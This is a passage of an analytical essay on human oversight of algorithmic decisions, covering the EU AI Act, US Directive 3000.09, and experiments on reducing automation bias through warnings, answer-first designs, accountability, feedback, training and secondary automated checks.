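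The transitional clause on artificialintelligenceact.eu applies the Act to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the new dates. A private employer could therefore keep using an unaltered hiring tool without meeting Article 14, and a developer might hesitate to redesign a poor approval screen if the change would bring the whole tool under the Act. Providers and deployers of existing systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. Cooley presents 2030 as a new deadline for all public-authority systems, but the clause concerns only those already on the market.

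The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes (text in ETO AGORA, an online collection of AI laws), so it would not cover Lavender, Maven or Patriot.

### The American standard of human judgment

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The United States has deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot, and a commander may exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where, when and against what to use the weapon.

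In some respects the directive is more concrete than Article 14. It calls for realistic testing, training, and controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status. Better feedback might have reminded the Patriot tactical director that his batteries were in automatic mode. The directive also requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. However, it exempts from this approval certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle one by one, a job much like that of Patriot's automatic mode.

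The directive leaves a larger gap for software that recommends targets. It governs weapons, and a missile that a person fires at a chosen building is at most semi-autonomous, no matter how the person chose the building. Maven can therefore influence thousands of choices without the senior review that an autonomous weapon might need. Article 14 fits such software better because it explicitly mentions systems that make recommendations for people to decide on, but it does not bind armies.

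### Whether oversight excuses the tool

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight expected of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. An agency can answer doubts about accuracy by pointing to the reviewer, and can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. The doctors' signatures on Cigna's automated refusals show how this could happen outside government.

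One reply is that a weak check is still a check. Call screeners in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were too low, and in Dane County decisions based on the risk tool alone would have been worse than the judge's. Removing the people would have removed corrections they were really making. But a reviewer does not always improve on the tool. In the earlier notation, the reviewer helps only if the errors caught outnumber the correct outputs wrongly overridden:

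ec > (1 − e)w.

If a tool is wrong in 4% of cases and a reviewer catches half of those errors, the review reduces total errors only if the reviewer overrides less than about 2% of the correct outputs.

Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that the tool suits the decision and that evidence supports the agency's plan for human oversight. It would then submit this case to public review. Green does not propose leaving the tool in sole charge. An agency could still keep a weak reviewer, but it could not treat the reviewer's presence as a reason to accept a bad tool.

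### Warnings

An agency required to supply such evidence could find some in experiments on particular remedies. The duty to keep reviewers aware of automation bias is based on the assumption that awareness helps. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports three experiments that come close to testing this. Participants did the tissue-sample task described earlier, some of them after reading a short message about the AI's mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

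| Experiment and message | First 60 samples, AI on | Last 25 samples, AI off |
|---|---|---|
| First: no message about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| First: 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| First: 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Second: no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| Second: AI can be biased and make errors | about 17% | about 14% |
| Third: no warning | 35% | 24% |
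| Third: AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
| Third: warned, but never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments are encouraging. The third repeated the second with new participants, and the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. The error rate was 31 points higher for unwarned participants and 28 points higher for warned ones than for the group that never had the AI. Once the AI was off, the warned group was no longer significantly worse than the group that never had it, which the researchers count as a success. But the warned group was not significantly better than the unwarned group.

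Vicente and Matute recommend telling people a tool's error rate instead of its accuracy. The evidence for this is weak, because the groups told "20% wrong" and "80% correct" did not differ significantly. But the advice is easy to follow, and neither message made people noticeably worse at judging the samples the AI got right. A warning that doesn't fit the tool could do harm, since another study they cite found that warning people about bias made them less likely to trust a fair model.

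Lack of awareness does not seem to have been the main problem. In the third experiment, 81% of unwarned participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, compared with 85% of those who were warned. In the first experiment, participants who were told nothing about the AI's accuracy gave the best estimate of its error rate (22%, against a true rate of 17%) but still made the most errors. A provider could therefore satisfy a duty to make reviewers aware without preventing most of their mistakes.

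A warning that people read only once takes no time from later cases, so it could in principle work under a short deadline. The experiments did not test this.

### Answering first and forced pauses

Other remedies change when people see the AI's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three steps meant to make people reflect, in an online experiment with 199 participants. People had to answer before seeing the advice, wait for it to appear, or ask for it. Taken together, these steps reduced reliance on wrong advice significantly more than simply showing an explanation did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

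A forced pause is poorly suited to a short deadline. Requiring people to ask for advice takes little time, but participants in the chatbot experiments had to ask and still followed most of the wrong answers they received.

Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation has better support under time pressure. In the alien-doctor experiment, it reduced agreement with the AI's poor recommendations by 5 points without timers and by 15 points with them, and average scores were slightly higher. But the timers were not a hard limit, and a hard limit might leave people no time to think through a first answer.

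Recording reviewers' first answers also shows an organisation how often the tool changes their minds, which VioGén's 95% acceptance rate does not show. But those answers may not stay independent of the tool. In the face experiment, people's first answers drifted towards the classifier's bias as they worked with it.

### Accountability, rewards and feedback

The early aviation studies only compared people who already felt more or less accountable. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) describes a later experiment that controlled which students were accountable. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. The simulated flights required quick responses, so accountability can apparently help people who must decide fast, at least when the correct reading is on the same screen.

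The effect of accountability depends on what people have to answer for. If a Kentucky judge expects blame for releasing someone against a tool's advice but none for following it, more accountability could produce more deference. Vicente and Matute raise the same possibility for easy tasks, where people might follow advice they can see is wrong so that they aren't held responsible for contradicting it.

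Rewards combined with feedback produced the largest measured improvement in rejecting wrong advice. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 238 people 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every question whether they had been right. Another 212 people received neither the rewards nor the feedback.

| | No reward or feedback | Reward and feedback |
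|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, once people had opened the chatbot | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers rejected, once people had opened the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Correct when the available chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Correct on the question without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

People rejected twice as many of the chatbot's wrong answers and followed more of its right ones, so they were not just becoming suspicious of everything. Part of the improvement came from thinking harder in general, since accuracy rose most on the question without the chatbot. People who opened the chatbot still followed 58% of its wrong answers.

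The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. The bonus in the emissions experiment had no clear effect, so feedback may matter more. Feedback is also harder to provide at work, because someone has to know the right answer. An organisation could mix in cases it has already verified, as airport security does when it inserts images of fake threats into X-ray scans. Verifying these cases takes time, and so does reviewing them.

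No participant in these experiments had both the reward and the 30-second limit. Motivation may help people use a short review better, but it does not give them more time to open a file.

### Training and familiarity with AI

Training gives mixed results. Teaching Skitka's students about automation errors cut the number of wrong directions they followed by about a third, even when they had only ten seconds to respond. It did not reduce their omission errors, in which they missed problems the system failed to flag. The doctors in Pakistan had training and ample time, but ChatGPT's errors still misled them.

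People may learn more from seeing a tool fail than from being told that it can. Vicente and Matute describe one study in which participants learned about an AI's limitations and followed its wrong advice anyway. In some studies, people who saw an AI make mistakes from the start followed it less. Trainers could deliberately show people such mistakes early, but those people may then reject good advice as well. Whether such training still works under a short deadline is unknown.

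People's reliance on AI advice also varies with their general knowledge of AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task with advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course might therefore move some reviewers from mild distrust to too much trust. But the study compared people who already differed in knowledge, so it cannot show what a course would do. It also did not compare short and long deadlines.

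The Omnibus has weakened the Act's general duty on AI training. Providers and deployers previously had to "ensure" that their staff understood AI well enough. Under the new wording, the Commission and member states "support and facilitate" providers' and deployers' efforts. Cooley says this reduces what each organisation has to prove.

### A second automated check

Speed is the main attraction of having another program check the first. It can examine every case in seconds, including the ones a hurried reviewer would skip. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, proposes AI that continuously challenges targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. The article reports no trial of the idea, and it acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. (Its figure of 86 seconds per decision, for 1,000 strikes in a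 day, assumes that people reviewed the targets one after another.)

The danger is that reviewers will defer to the second program as well, and treat its silence as proof that a case is sound. Let d be the share of the first tool's errors that the second program flags. Suppose the reviewer corrects every flagged error but only a share u of the unflagged ones. The share of errors that survive is then

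(1 − d)(1 − u).

Suppose the reviewer caught half of all errors before the second program was added, and now catches only 10% of the unflagged ones. If the program flags 80% of errors, 18% survive instead of 50%. If it flags only 30%, then 63% survive, which is more than before the program was added. With these catch rates, the program has to flag a little over 44% of errors to reduce the number that survive.

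Whether an automated check can catch an error depends largely on its data. At Minab, a program that consulted only the military's database would have repeated the database's mistake, so Maven's new checks should benefit from using more public information. A second hiring tool trained on the same past shortlists as the first would probably share its preferences, and might miss most of the errors about the group the first tool treats worst.

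The second program can also raise false alarms. If it flags 5% of the correct outputs, a batch of 1,000 cases with 100 errors will produce 45 false alarms. Clearing them at 15 minutes each would take more than 11 hours. Under a tight deadline, managers may start ignoring the flags, as commanders reportedly ignored warnings about old intelligence before the strike on Minab.

An organisation could limit deference by running the second program only after the reviewer has decided, and sending back the cases on which they disagree. Reviewers could not then be reassured by the lack of a warning during their first review, and only the disputed cases would take longer. They would still know that another check was coming and might leave the difficult cases to it. The organisation could test for this by planting errors that the second program is known to miss and counting how many the reviewers catch.
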